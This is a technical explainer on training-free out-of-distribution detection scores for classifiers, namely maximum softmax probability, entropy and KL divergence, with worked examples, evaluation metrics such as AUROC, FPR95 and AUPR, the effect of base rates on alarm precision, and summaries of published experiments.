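# Maximum softmax probability, entropy and the Gini coefficient as training-free out-of-distribution scores

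## What an out-of-distribution score does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. It matters especially for classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, because a classifier picks one of its classes for every input. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject the selfies, but it labels each one as a dish. In open-set recognition, one closely related task, researchers train a classifier on some of a dataset's classes and test it on all of them. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) treats the two problems as near equivalents.

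The simplest detectors compute one number from the class probabilities that the classifier already produces. That number can be the largest probability, the Shannon entropy (a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the classes) or the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the largest probability as a baseline for later methods.

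### From logits to a decision

Take a small image classifier with three classes: cat, dog and truck. A photograph of a cat enters the network as an array of pixel values, and the last layer returns three real numbers, one per class. These numbers are the logits. Suppose they are 4.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so the classifier turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. For K classes with logits z₁, …, z_K, the probability of class i is

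p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives 87.6% for cat, 11.8% for dog and 0.6% for truck. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability.

A detector adds a scoring function s, which reduces the network's output for input x to a single number, and a threshold τ, which turns that number into a decision. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) classifies x as in-distribution if s(x) ≥ τ and out-of-distribution if s(x) < τ. With the largest probability as the score and τ at 0.6, the cat scores 0.876 and is classified as in-distribution. For an image of an airplane, the network returns logits of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.9, which give probabilities of 42.6%, 25.8% and 31.6%. The classifier still predicts "cat", but the score of 0.426 is below the threshold, so the detector flags the image,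 perhaps for a person to look at.

In this report, a higher score means the input looks more familiar. The largest probability and the Gini coefficient already follow this convention. Entropy and Gini impurity (one minus the sum of the squared probabilities) rise as the probabilities spread out, so their negatives serve as scores.

### Why the softmax has no "none of these"

The airplane was an easy case because its logits happened to be close together, which the classifier does not guarantee. The softmax divides 100% of the probability among the known classes, whatever the image shows. It also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the cat's logits changes 4, 2 and −1 to −6, −8 and −11, but the probabilities stay exactly the same. A network could return very low logits for every class, which might suggest that the image belongs to none of them, but the probabilities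 would not show this.

The closest a three-class classifier can come to "none of these" is to give each class a probability of one third. But it should give the same output for a blurred photograph that could equally well show a cat, a dog or a truck. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call doubt about which known label fits "label uncertainty", and distinguish it from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A score built on class probabilities measures label uncertainty and is used as a proxy for the second kind of doubt.

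No training example teaches a cat–dog classifier what to do with an airplane, because every example is labeled cat or dog and the usual training loss rewards probability on that label. Li and colleagues observe that the classifier may still label an airplane with confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was also confident on random noise, giving it a mean top probability of 91%. Adding an explicit "none of these" class requires retraining, and Li and colleagues argue that it leaves the underlying mismatch in place. Their argument rules out a guarantee that the scores will work, but they grant that such methods sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks.

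### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that produced the training data, and OOD inputs come from another one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work of how different the two must be, and gave their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that covers about 40 detection methods. Their definition compares distributions over pairs of an input and its label, and requires that they barely overlap. For every share δ below 1 and every positive amount ε, some region of such pairs must hold more than δ of the OOD probability and less than ε of the ID probability. A car with the label "car" has probability zero in a dataset of animals, so it is OOD there.

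An input can depart from the training data through a semantic shift, where its class is new, or a covariate shift, where its class is known but its appearance has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives a bicycle as an example of the first, for a system that has never learned that category, and familiar categories seen at night as an example of the second. Most researchers reserve the word OOD for new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), for example, counts inputs with a changed appearance as ID because the classifier should handle them, and Zhang and colleagues likewise want a classifier to still recognize a blurry dog as a dog. The 2021 survey allows exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse anything that departs from its training data.

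Scores do not follow this division. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the leading detectors of the time relied heavily on changes in appearance and could easily mistake known classes in an unusual style for OOD inputs. The division is also not always clear. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect be a classifier of animals and vehicles, and then a cat could count as either a new class or an odd-looking member of an old one. While assembling ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues also found pairs of classes, such as violin and viola, that human labellers cannot reliably tell apart in photographs. They removed the doubtful classes, partly through 20 hours of manual selection, and kept 637.

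Researchers further sort OOD data by difficulty. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, defined near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD datasets as those that also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) as near-OOD data, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD data. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K are so varied that "near" has no clear meaning, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well detectors performed on them. Far-OOD inputs are therefore easier to detect on ImageNet partly because of how the groups were defined.

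### Training-free scores and their thresholds

A training-free score, also called a post-hoc score, uses a finished classifier without changing its weights or running a second model. It needs only one ordinary pass through the network and a little arithmetic on K probabilities. Yang, Zhou and colleagues note that this is useful in production systems, where retraining may cost too much. Post-hoc methods also include some not treated here, which compare an input's internal features with those of stored training images. The largest probability, the entropy and the Gini coefficient need no stored data and have no settings to tune.

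They do need data to set a threshold. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, describe the usual source, a validation set of ID examples. Suppose an engineer holds back 1,000 ID images from training, computes their scores, sorts them from lowest to highest and sets τ at the 51st value. Barring ties, the detector then accepts 950 of these images and flags 50. The images must be held out because networks tend to be more confident on images they have trained on, so using training images would set the threshold too high.

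This procedure uses no OOD data, so it controls only the false-alarm rate. About 5% of future ID inputs will trigger an alarm, provided they resemble the held-out images. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that the false-alarm rate differs from class to class under a single threshold, so a change in the mix of classes changes the overall rate. The share of OOD inputs that the detector misses depends on what those inputs are.

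### AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a detector that never flags an input is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore report three other measures, which they compute on a test set whose inputs are labeled ID or OOD.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Suppose three ID images score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD images score 0.85, 0.50 and 0.40. The ID image at 0.95 scores higher than all three OOD images, and those at 0.80 and 0.60 each score higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in seven of the nine ID–OOD pairs, giving an AUROC of 7/9, or 77.8%. This equals the area under the curve that plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the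 threshold is lowered. Chance gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Zhang and colleagues measured 76% on near-OOD images and 85% on far-OOD images when they applied the largest-probability score to an ImageNet classifier.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all six numbers would leave it at 7/9. This makes it convenient for comparing scores with different units, such as a probability and an entropy, but it doesn't show how far apart the two groups lie. The AUROC also averages over all thresholds, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) stresses that a deployed detector uses only one.

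FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, show how much it can add to AUROC. They tested ODIN, a detector that takes the largest probability after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its FPR95 was 4% on Tiny ImageNet, 11% on LSUN (a set of scenes) and 51% on SVHN (house numbers). The AUROC on SVHN was 89.9%, even though the detector accepted about half of the images. OpenOOD classes SVHN as far-OOD for CIFAR-10, so far-OOD inputs are not always easy to detect.

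FPR95 has two definitions, and figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same one. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the one given here, with ID as the positive class. *What Information Matters?* (2026) uses the reverse, the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two numbers can differ widely for the same detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both definitions in the literature, along with papers that don't specify which they use. The AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

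The AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, also depends on which class is treated as positive. Precision is the share of inputs marked positive that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that the detector finds. A common way to estimate the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive. In the six-image example with ID as positive, the ID images are at ranks 1, 3 and 4 from the highest score down, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their average is 80.6%. With OOD as positive, the ranking runs from the lowest score up, the OOD images are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, and the average is 86.7%. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR also depends on the share of positives in the test set. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that an uninformative detector has an AUPR roughly equal to that share, which is 50% on a balanced set and 1% when one input in a hundred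 is positive.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Those proportions matter a great deal in practice. For example, a detector might receive 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and use a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, with an FPR95 of 50%, about the same as ODIN's on the house numbers.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| OOD | 50 | 50 | 100 |
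| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 545 alarms, of which 50 (about 9%) are correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of an alarm. It may be acceptable to a reviewer, who finds half of the OOD inputs by checking 545 images instead of 10,000. But a vehicle that stops at every alarm would stop unnecessarily ten times out of eleven.

The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the share of OOD inputs, c the share of them that the detector catches and a the share of ID inputs it flags, then

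precision of the alarms = πc / (πc + (1 − π)a).

Here π = 0.01, c = 0.5 and a = 0.05. On a balanced benchmark, with π = 0.5, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Even if a better score let the detector catch all 100 OOD inputs at this threshold, the 495 false alarms would remain and only 17% of alarms would be correct.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in computer networks in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds it still neglected. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the effect on a system that detects economic announcements from futures prices, checking its detections against official release calendars. The share of detections that were false was zero when every candidate moment was a real announcement, 9% when 82% were real, and 82% when about 10% were real.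 Averaging the precision from the first two settings would have predicted 95.5% for the third, but the measured precision was 18.3%. The same formula applies to image classifiers.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies it to detectors of AI-generated images and recommends that practitioners derive thresholds from their own base rate. In the example above, for half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about 50 of the 9,900 ID inputs (0.5% instead of 5%) and still catch 50 OOD inputs. Lowering the threshold to reach that rate also lets more OOD inputs through, and neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 shows how many.

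## Maximum softmax probability

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts. For an input x with class probabilities p₁, …, p_K,

MSP(x) = max(p₁, …, p_K).

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability obtained by applying the softmax to the network's logits for an input. It was 0.876 for the cat photograph described earlier and 0.426 for the airplane. Some authors flip the sign so that a higher number means a more suspect input, as in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of classifiers for plant diseases.

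The MSP of a K-class classifier can't fall below 1/K, because K probabilities smaller than 1/K would add up to less than 1. A value of 0.5 is therefore the lowest possible score with two classes but a fairly high one with a thousand, so a threshold chosen for one classifier usually won't suit another.

### The gaps between the logits

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_max), where z_max is the largest logit, gives a more revealing form, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) derive in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

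MSP(x) = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(z_j − z_max) over all the other classes j).

The score depends only on how far the other logits lie below the largest. For the cat, "dog" lies 2 below and "truck" lies 5 below, so the score is 1/(1 + exp(−2) + exp(−5)) = 1/(1 + 0.135 + 0.007) = 0.876. The airplane's other two logits lie only 0.3 and 0.5 below the largest, so its score is lower, at 1/(1 + 0.741 + 0.607) = 0.426.

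Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest gap between them is enough for high confidence. In a two-class classifier, a gap of 1 gives an MSP of 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that many wrong predictions have high confidence because small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal, so a network seldom spreads its probability evenly, even on OOD inputs.

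The MSP also depends on the number of classes, since every extra class adds a term to the softmax denominator. Suppose all the other logits are exactly 5 below the largest. The MSP is then 94% with ten classes but 13% with a thousand, and the gap would have to grow to about 9.7 to restore 94%. Real logits are less regular, and most of the thousand usually lie much further below the largest.

### Why OOD inputs tend to score lower

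The argument for using the MSP as an OOD score has two premises: training pushes ID inputs towards one class, and OOD inputs lack the features that produce this push. If both hold, the largest probability should tend to be lower on OOD inputs.

The first premise follows from the way classifiers learn. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its derivative with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. For the cat photograph, the derivatives are −0.124 for cat, +0.118 for dog and +0.006 for truck. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative, so it raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. Liu and colleagues derive the same result for any number of classes. The softmax never gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, so widening the gap would always reduce the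 loss further. This argument covers only the training images. New photographs of cats get a high MSP if the network has learned features that they share with the training photographs, and high test accuracy suggests that it has.

The second premise is empirical, because the classifier never trains on OOD inputs. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an account of how the classifier responds to them. Just before the logits, a network computes a list of numbers called features, many of which are large when some pattern is present in the image and near zero otherwise. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features. An object from an unknown class usually activates fewer of the features that count in favour of any known class, so its largest logit is lower. On this view, logit-based detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to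 the presence of new ones.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with an activation above 1. Images from the six known classes had about 10 such features on average, and images from the other four classes had about 6. In a second experiment, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. They blurred the object in each known image to find which features responded to the object rather than the background. For the unknown image with the lowest top logit, the object features that normally raise the logit contributed 6.2 less than their average on known images. The other object features lowered it by only another 1.3. Over all 857 unknown images, the features that normally raise the logit explained almost all the variation in the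 top logit. But these features contributed more than their average on known images when the unknown images looked most familiar, so the second premise fails for those images.

This evidence concerns the largest logit, but the MSP depends on the gaps between logits, so weaker features lower it only if they also bring the logits closer together. They do so automatically in a network without biases (constants added to its weighted sums). Halving all the final features of the cat photograph would halve its logits to 2, 1 and −0.5, and the MSP would drop from 88% to 69%. If all the features were zero, each class would get a probability of one third.

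Real networks do have biases, and in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied what networks predict when the features weaken. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training data to varying degrees. They measured the difference by training a small second model to tell the two sets of data apart. The easier this was, the closer the predictions came to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, so on CIFAR-10 it is 10% for every class. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the signal from shifted inputs shrank in the later layers, so the biases determined most of the output. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output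 was close to the optimal constant solution.

These results partly support the second premise. The shifted inputs were mainly known classes with a changed appearance, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches, whereas OOD detection mostly concerns new classes. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (images altered on purpose to mislead a network), and could not fully explain when the pattern holds. Their definition of the optimal constant solution also implies a problem when one class dominates the training data. If 90% of the training images show healthy leaves, the optimal constant solution gives "healthy" a probability of 90%. Inputs whose predictions drift towards it would then get a high MSP, and the detector would accept them.

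New classes that closely resemble the known ones cause the clearest failures. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, use the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier's tendency to assign such inputs to a known class with high confidence. For example, an unknown mushroom that looks like an edible species has most of that species' features. They tested classifiers on 745 known bird species and grouped the unknown species by taxonomic distance, from other members of the same genus to organisms that are not animals. They report that, on the closest species, scores based on the largest logit or the largest probability still did better than disagreement between several networks or distance to the nearest training image.

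### The experiments of 2016

Researchers had put thresholds on softmax probabilities before 2016. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that this somewhat improved the rejection of unknown classes but did not deal with "fooling images", which are unrecognisable to people but which a network classifies with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel's contribution was to test the idea on many kinds of data with common measures.

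They trained ordinary classifiers for images, text and speech. They used a small network with three layers of 256 units for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a much deeper residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ID inputs were the test images of each dataset, including those the classifier got wrong. The OOD inputs came from other datasets, from random noise or, for some of the text classifiers, from topics left out of training. The table shows some of the results.

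| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP of the OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST (printed letters) | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
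| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| 40 Reuters news topics | 12 held-out topics | 95% | 47% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

All of these AUROCs are above chance by a statistically significant margin, but they vary widely. The last two rows come from a model that labels each word's part of speech, so the detector had to judge single words. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close in style to the newswire text. The model could apply what it had learned to most of the weblogs' words, and its mean MSP on the weblogs was 93%.

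The speech experiments show that the MSP detects noisy inputs better when the noise also makes the classifier less accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel first trained a recurrent network to recognise the sounds of English and then mixed noise from airports, trains, restaurants and other places into the recordings. The noise more than doubled the network's errors, and the MSP separated clean from noisy recordings with an AUROC of 98% to 100%. They then repeated the test with a different kind of network, whose error rate barely rose, from 29.7% on short stretches of clean sound to 30.4% on noisy ones. The AUROC for the same types of noise ranged from 68% to 94%. The recordings were just as unusual in both tests, but a score computed from the class probabilities can detect a change in the input only if the change affects those probabilities.

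For the second network, they also trained an extra component that reconstructs the input and scores how normal it is. This raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%, which shows that the network's internal features held information that the MSP did not capture. The component's score is not training-free, because the component must be trained, partly on examples distorted with artificial noise.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MSP to find a classifier's mistakes on in-distribution inputs. The AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. A low MSP can therefore come from a difficult image of a known class as well as from an image of an unknown class.

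Several later methods, including ODIN, kept the MSP as their final score but changed how the network produces the probabilities. Another method in Salehi and colleagues' table, Outlier Exposure, trains the network on an additional set of outliers. In 2026, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* still used the plain MSP as the baseline for its other methods.

### A misleading probability and a useful ranking

Maximum softmax probability separated MNIST test digits from Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 90%, so a random test digit scored higher than a random noise image about nine times out of ten. This was despite the classifier's mean probability of 91% on the noise, which on its own would suggest that it had recognised a digit in nearly every image.

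Both numbers can be true because the AUROC compares the noise with the digits, and the digits presumably scored even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel do not report the mean MSP for the digits, but the classifier got only 1.7% of them wrong. To get close to both figures with a small example, suppose three digits score 0.999, 0.995 and 0.98, and three noise images score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.77. The noise has a mean score of 0.91. The first two digits score higher than all three noise images and the last digit scores higher than two, so the digit scores higher in eight of nine pairs, an AUROC of 89%.

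A useful threshold here is therefore close to 1. A threshold of 0.98, taken from the digits' own scores, accepts every digit and rejects two of the three noise images. A threshold of 0.5, which might seem natural for a probability, would accept all three noise images.

The rest of the table is consistent with this. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers had the same mean MSP on Gaussian noise, 77%, but the AUROC was 97% for the first and 88% for the second, probably because the CIFAR-100 classifier was less confident on its own test images, about a fifth of which it got wrong. The held-out newsgroups had a much lower mean MSP than the Omniglot characters (65% against 86%) but were harder to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the MSP is misleading on its own, but often enough for detection when compared with its usual values on ID inputs.

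### Many similar classes

A classifier can assign nearly all the probability to dog breeds and still give a photograph of a dog a low MSP. For example, ImageNet-1K has separate classes for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, which look much alike. If a photograph of one of them produces equal logits for both breeds and very low logits for everything else, each breed gets a probability of about 0.5. The MSP can't exceed 0.5 when the two breeds are tied, even though the image is in-distribution. With four equally plausible breeds, the limit would be 0.25.

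Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) identified this problem in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Unlike CIFAR-10, large datasets contain many classes that look alike, so a classifier spreads its probability over several of them. This also makes it harder to set a threshold. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector needs a threshold low enough to include most of the terriers the classifier is unsure about, and that threshold also accepts OOD images with similar scores.

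They compared the MSP with the largest raw logit, which does not fall when two breeds tie. A later section covers this score. On CIFAR-10 the average AUROCs were almost equal, at 90.1% for the MSP and 90.2% for the logit. On Places365, a dataset with 365 kinds of scene, they were 76.0% and 85.8%. This pattern would be expected if similar classes were making the MSP less accurate, but the raw logit also keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards, and this could explain part of the gain. The largest improvement on Places365 was on computer-generated blobs, from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scenes from outside the 365 categories, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

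Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained the same type of network on random subsets of ImageNet-1K with different numbers of classes, using 700 images per class, and used the MSP to detect OOD images. The FPR95 rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with all 1,000. Larger subsets were also more likely to contain classes that look alike, so the experiment does not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the number of classes.

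Their own method avoids the competition between lookalikes. It sorts the 1,000 classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gives each group its own softmax with an additional "others" class. An image counts as OOD if "others" gets a high probability in every group. A terrier that the network can't assign to a breed still gets a low probability of "others" among the animals, so the method accepts it. On four sets of OOD images, the average FPR95 was 40%, against 77% for the MSP. However, the new output layer needs training, and because the network learns the "others" classes explicitly, the improvement does not come from the grouping alone.

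Specialised classifiers can have the same problem with far fewer classes. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (Sergin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a steel mill's inspection system with 14 types of surface defect. Three are varieties of overfill that have a similar shape but differ in colour. An image that falls between two of these varieties would get a low MSP, although any inspector would call it overfill. Adding the probabilities of the three varieties would remove the ambiguity, but someone has to specify which classes belong together. Sergin and colleagues use a hierarchy of classes both to train the classifier and to score new images.

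*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tries another way of removing the competition between classes. It uses five separate outputs, each estimating the probability that the image belongs to one class. These probabilities do not have to add up to 1, so a high value for one class no longer forces the others down. This method also requires retraining the classifier.

### The rest of the probability

The MSP doesn't depend on how the classifier distributes the remaining probability. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives one image 0.5 for each of two classes and almost nothing for the other eight. It gives another image 0.5 for one class and about 0.056 for each of the other nine. Both images have an MSP of 0.5, so the detector treats them alike, although the first might be a dog of uncertain breed and the second an object that the classifier can't narrow down to a few classes.

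The formula with the gaps shows why. In the first image, one rival logit equals the largest and contributes a term of 1. In the second, nine rivals lie 2.2 below the largest and contribute about 0.11 each, so their total is also about 1. The MSP depends only on this total, so one close rival can have the same effect as many distant ones.

MSP ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, which matters more when the score is low. At an MSP of 0.99, the other classes total only 0.01, so its division has little effect on the overall distribution. At 0.5 or below, at least half of the probability lies outside the predicted class. With only two classes, MSP loses no information, because the larger probability determines the smaller one.

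## Shannon entropy of the predicted probabilities

Shannon entropy measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability over all the classes, including the share that does not go to its first choice. For class probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the predictive entropy is

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K).

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. High entropy suggests that an input is out-of-distribution, so the score is −H(p).

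−log p_i measures how surprising it would be to learn that the label is i. It is zero for a label with probability 1 and grows as the label becomes less likely. The classifier gave the cat photograph probabilities of 87.6% for cat, 11.8% for dog and 0.6% for truck, so the surprise would be 0.13 for "cat", 2.13 for "dog" and 5.13 for "truck". Weighting each value by its probability and adding the results gives an entropy of 0.40. The airplane's more even probabilities give an entropy of 1.08.

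Entropy is therefore the average surprise on learning the label, if the classifier's probabilities are right. They can't be right for an airplane, because none of the three labels is correct. If the classifier had given the airplane a 99% probability of being a cat, the entropy would have been about 0.06, and the airplane would have looked more familiar than the real cat.

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes have the same probability. With ten classes, the maximum is 2.30.

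| Probabilities over ten classes | MSP | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 for one class, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 for each of two classes | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.5 for one class, 0.056 for each of the others | 0.50 | 1.79 | 6 |
| 0.1 for every class | 0.10 | 2.30 | 10 |

The last column is exp(H), the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy. The two middle rows are the dog of uncertain breed and the object the classifier couldn't narrow down. They have the same MSP, but the second has much higher entropy. In the first row, the nine unlikely classes hold only 9% of the probability but contribute 0.41 of the total entropy of 0.50, because each would be very surprising.

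Entropy can also be written in terms of the gaps between the logits. The surprise of class j equals the surprise of the top class plus the gap between their logits, so averaging over the classes gives

H(p) = −log MSP + the sum of p_j (z_max − z_j) over all classes j.

For the cat photograph, the two parts are 0.13 and 0.27. Like the MSP, the entropy depends only on the gaps between the logits, not on their overall level.

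### Distance from the uniform distribution

Some researchers measure instead how far the probabilities are from uniform. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = the sum of p_i log(p_i / q_i) over all classes i.

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. For the uniform distribution u, every q_i is 1/K, so log(p_i / q_i) = log p_i + log K. The probabilities add up to 1, which gives

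KL(p‖u) = (the sum of p_i log p_i) + log K = log K − H(p).

The divergence can't be negative, so the entropy can't exceed log K. Since log K is the same for every input, the divergence and the negative entropy rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC, and only the threshold needs to shift by log K. Reversing the two distributions gives a different score, because KL(u‖p) grows without limit as the probability of any single class approaches zero.

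Hendrycks and Gimpel tried KL(p‖u) in 2016. They report in a footnote that its AUROCs and AUPRs were highly correlated with those of the MSP, but give no figures. The divergence therefore did well on the same tasks as the MSP, but the correlation doesn't show which did better.

### Comparing with the class frequencies

The uniform distribution is a natural reference point when the training data contain equally many examples of each class. When some classes are much more common, a classifier that learns nothing useful from an input may fall back on the class frequencies, as in the experiments of Kang and colleagues. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, therefore replaced u with r, the share of each class in the training data. Their score is

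KL(p‖r) = −H(p) − the sum of p_i log r_i over all classes i.

The additional term is larger when the classifier assigns more probability to rare classes. In the earlier example with 90% healthy leaves, an unfamiliar image whose prediction matches the class frequencies has a high MSP, but its KL(p‖r) is zero, the lowest possible value.

Gangal and colleagues tested the score on a dialogue system that sorts users' requests into 12 intents, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. Annotators wrote about 4,600 requests, such as "fix a pot of coffee", that fitted none of these intents, and other people checked them. The researchers also ran the test with the intents merged into three broad ones. For a third test, they left some intents out of training on SNIPS, a dataset of seven intents with nearly equal frequencies. The table shows average AUROCs over five runs.

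| Test | MSP | Divergence from uniform | Divergence from class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 intents, written OOD requests | 70.8% | 76.9% | 95.8% |
| 3 broad intents, written OOD requests | 71.6% | 79.1% | 93.5% |
| SNIPS, held-out intents | 93.5% | 94.5% | about 94.5% |

The class frequencies made a large difference on the written requests and almost none on SNIPS, where r is close to u. They also helped much more than switching from MSP to entropy. On the 12 intents, MSP reached the same 76.9% as entropy when the researchers divided the logits by 1,000 before the softmax, so rescaling the logits worked as well as switching to entropy. The best method reached 98.2%, but it required training a different kind of classifier and a separate language model.

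Computing KL(p‖r) requires no retraining, only a count of the training examples in each class. But the score can be too low for confident predictions of the most common class. In the leaf example, a fully confident prediction of "healthy" scores log(1/0.9) = 0.11, while an even split between "healthy" and "diseased" scores 0.51, so the detector would rank the evenly split image as more familiar. The dialogue results show that the score can work well despite this, but an engineer should check how often it flags ordinary examples of the largest class.

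### What the other classes add

Unlike MSP, entropy depends on how the probability outside the top class is divided among the other classes. The usual argument for entropy over MSP is that entropy uses every output of the network and MSP uses only one, and *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason for choosing entropy. This slightly overstates the difference, because every logit affects the MSP through the softmax denominator.

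How much this adds depends on how much probability remains. If m is the MSP and q is the distribution of the remaining probability, rescaled to add up to 1, then

H(p) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) + (1 − m) H(q).

The first two terms depend only on the MSP. With ten classes, H(q) lies between 0 and log 9, or 2.20. At an MSP of 0.5, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.79, depending on how the other nine classes share the remaining probability. At an MSP of 0.99, the range narrows to between 0.056 and 0.078. An image with an MSP of 0.98 has an entropy of at least 0.098, so both scores rank it as more suspect than any image with an MSP of 0.99. If a classifier's MSP is nearly always close to 1, entropy and MSP should therefore produce similar rankings.

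Macêdo and colleagues compared entropy with MSP on two image classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet. They trained each network separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), then tested each trained classifier on three OOD datasets, for 18 combinations in total. With ordinary training, replacing MSP with entropy helped only a little. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 86.5% to 86.8%. They conclude that entropy does not significantly outperform MSP on networks whose outputs have low entropy.

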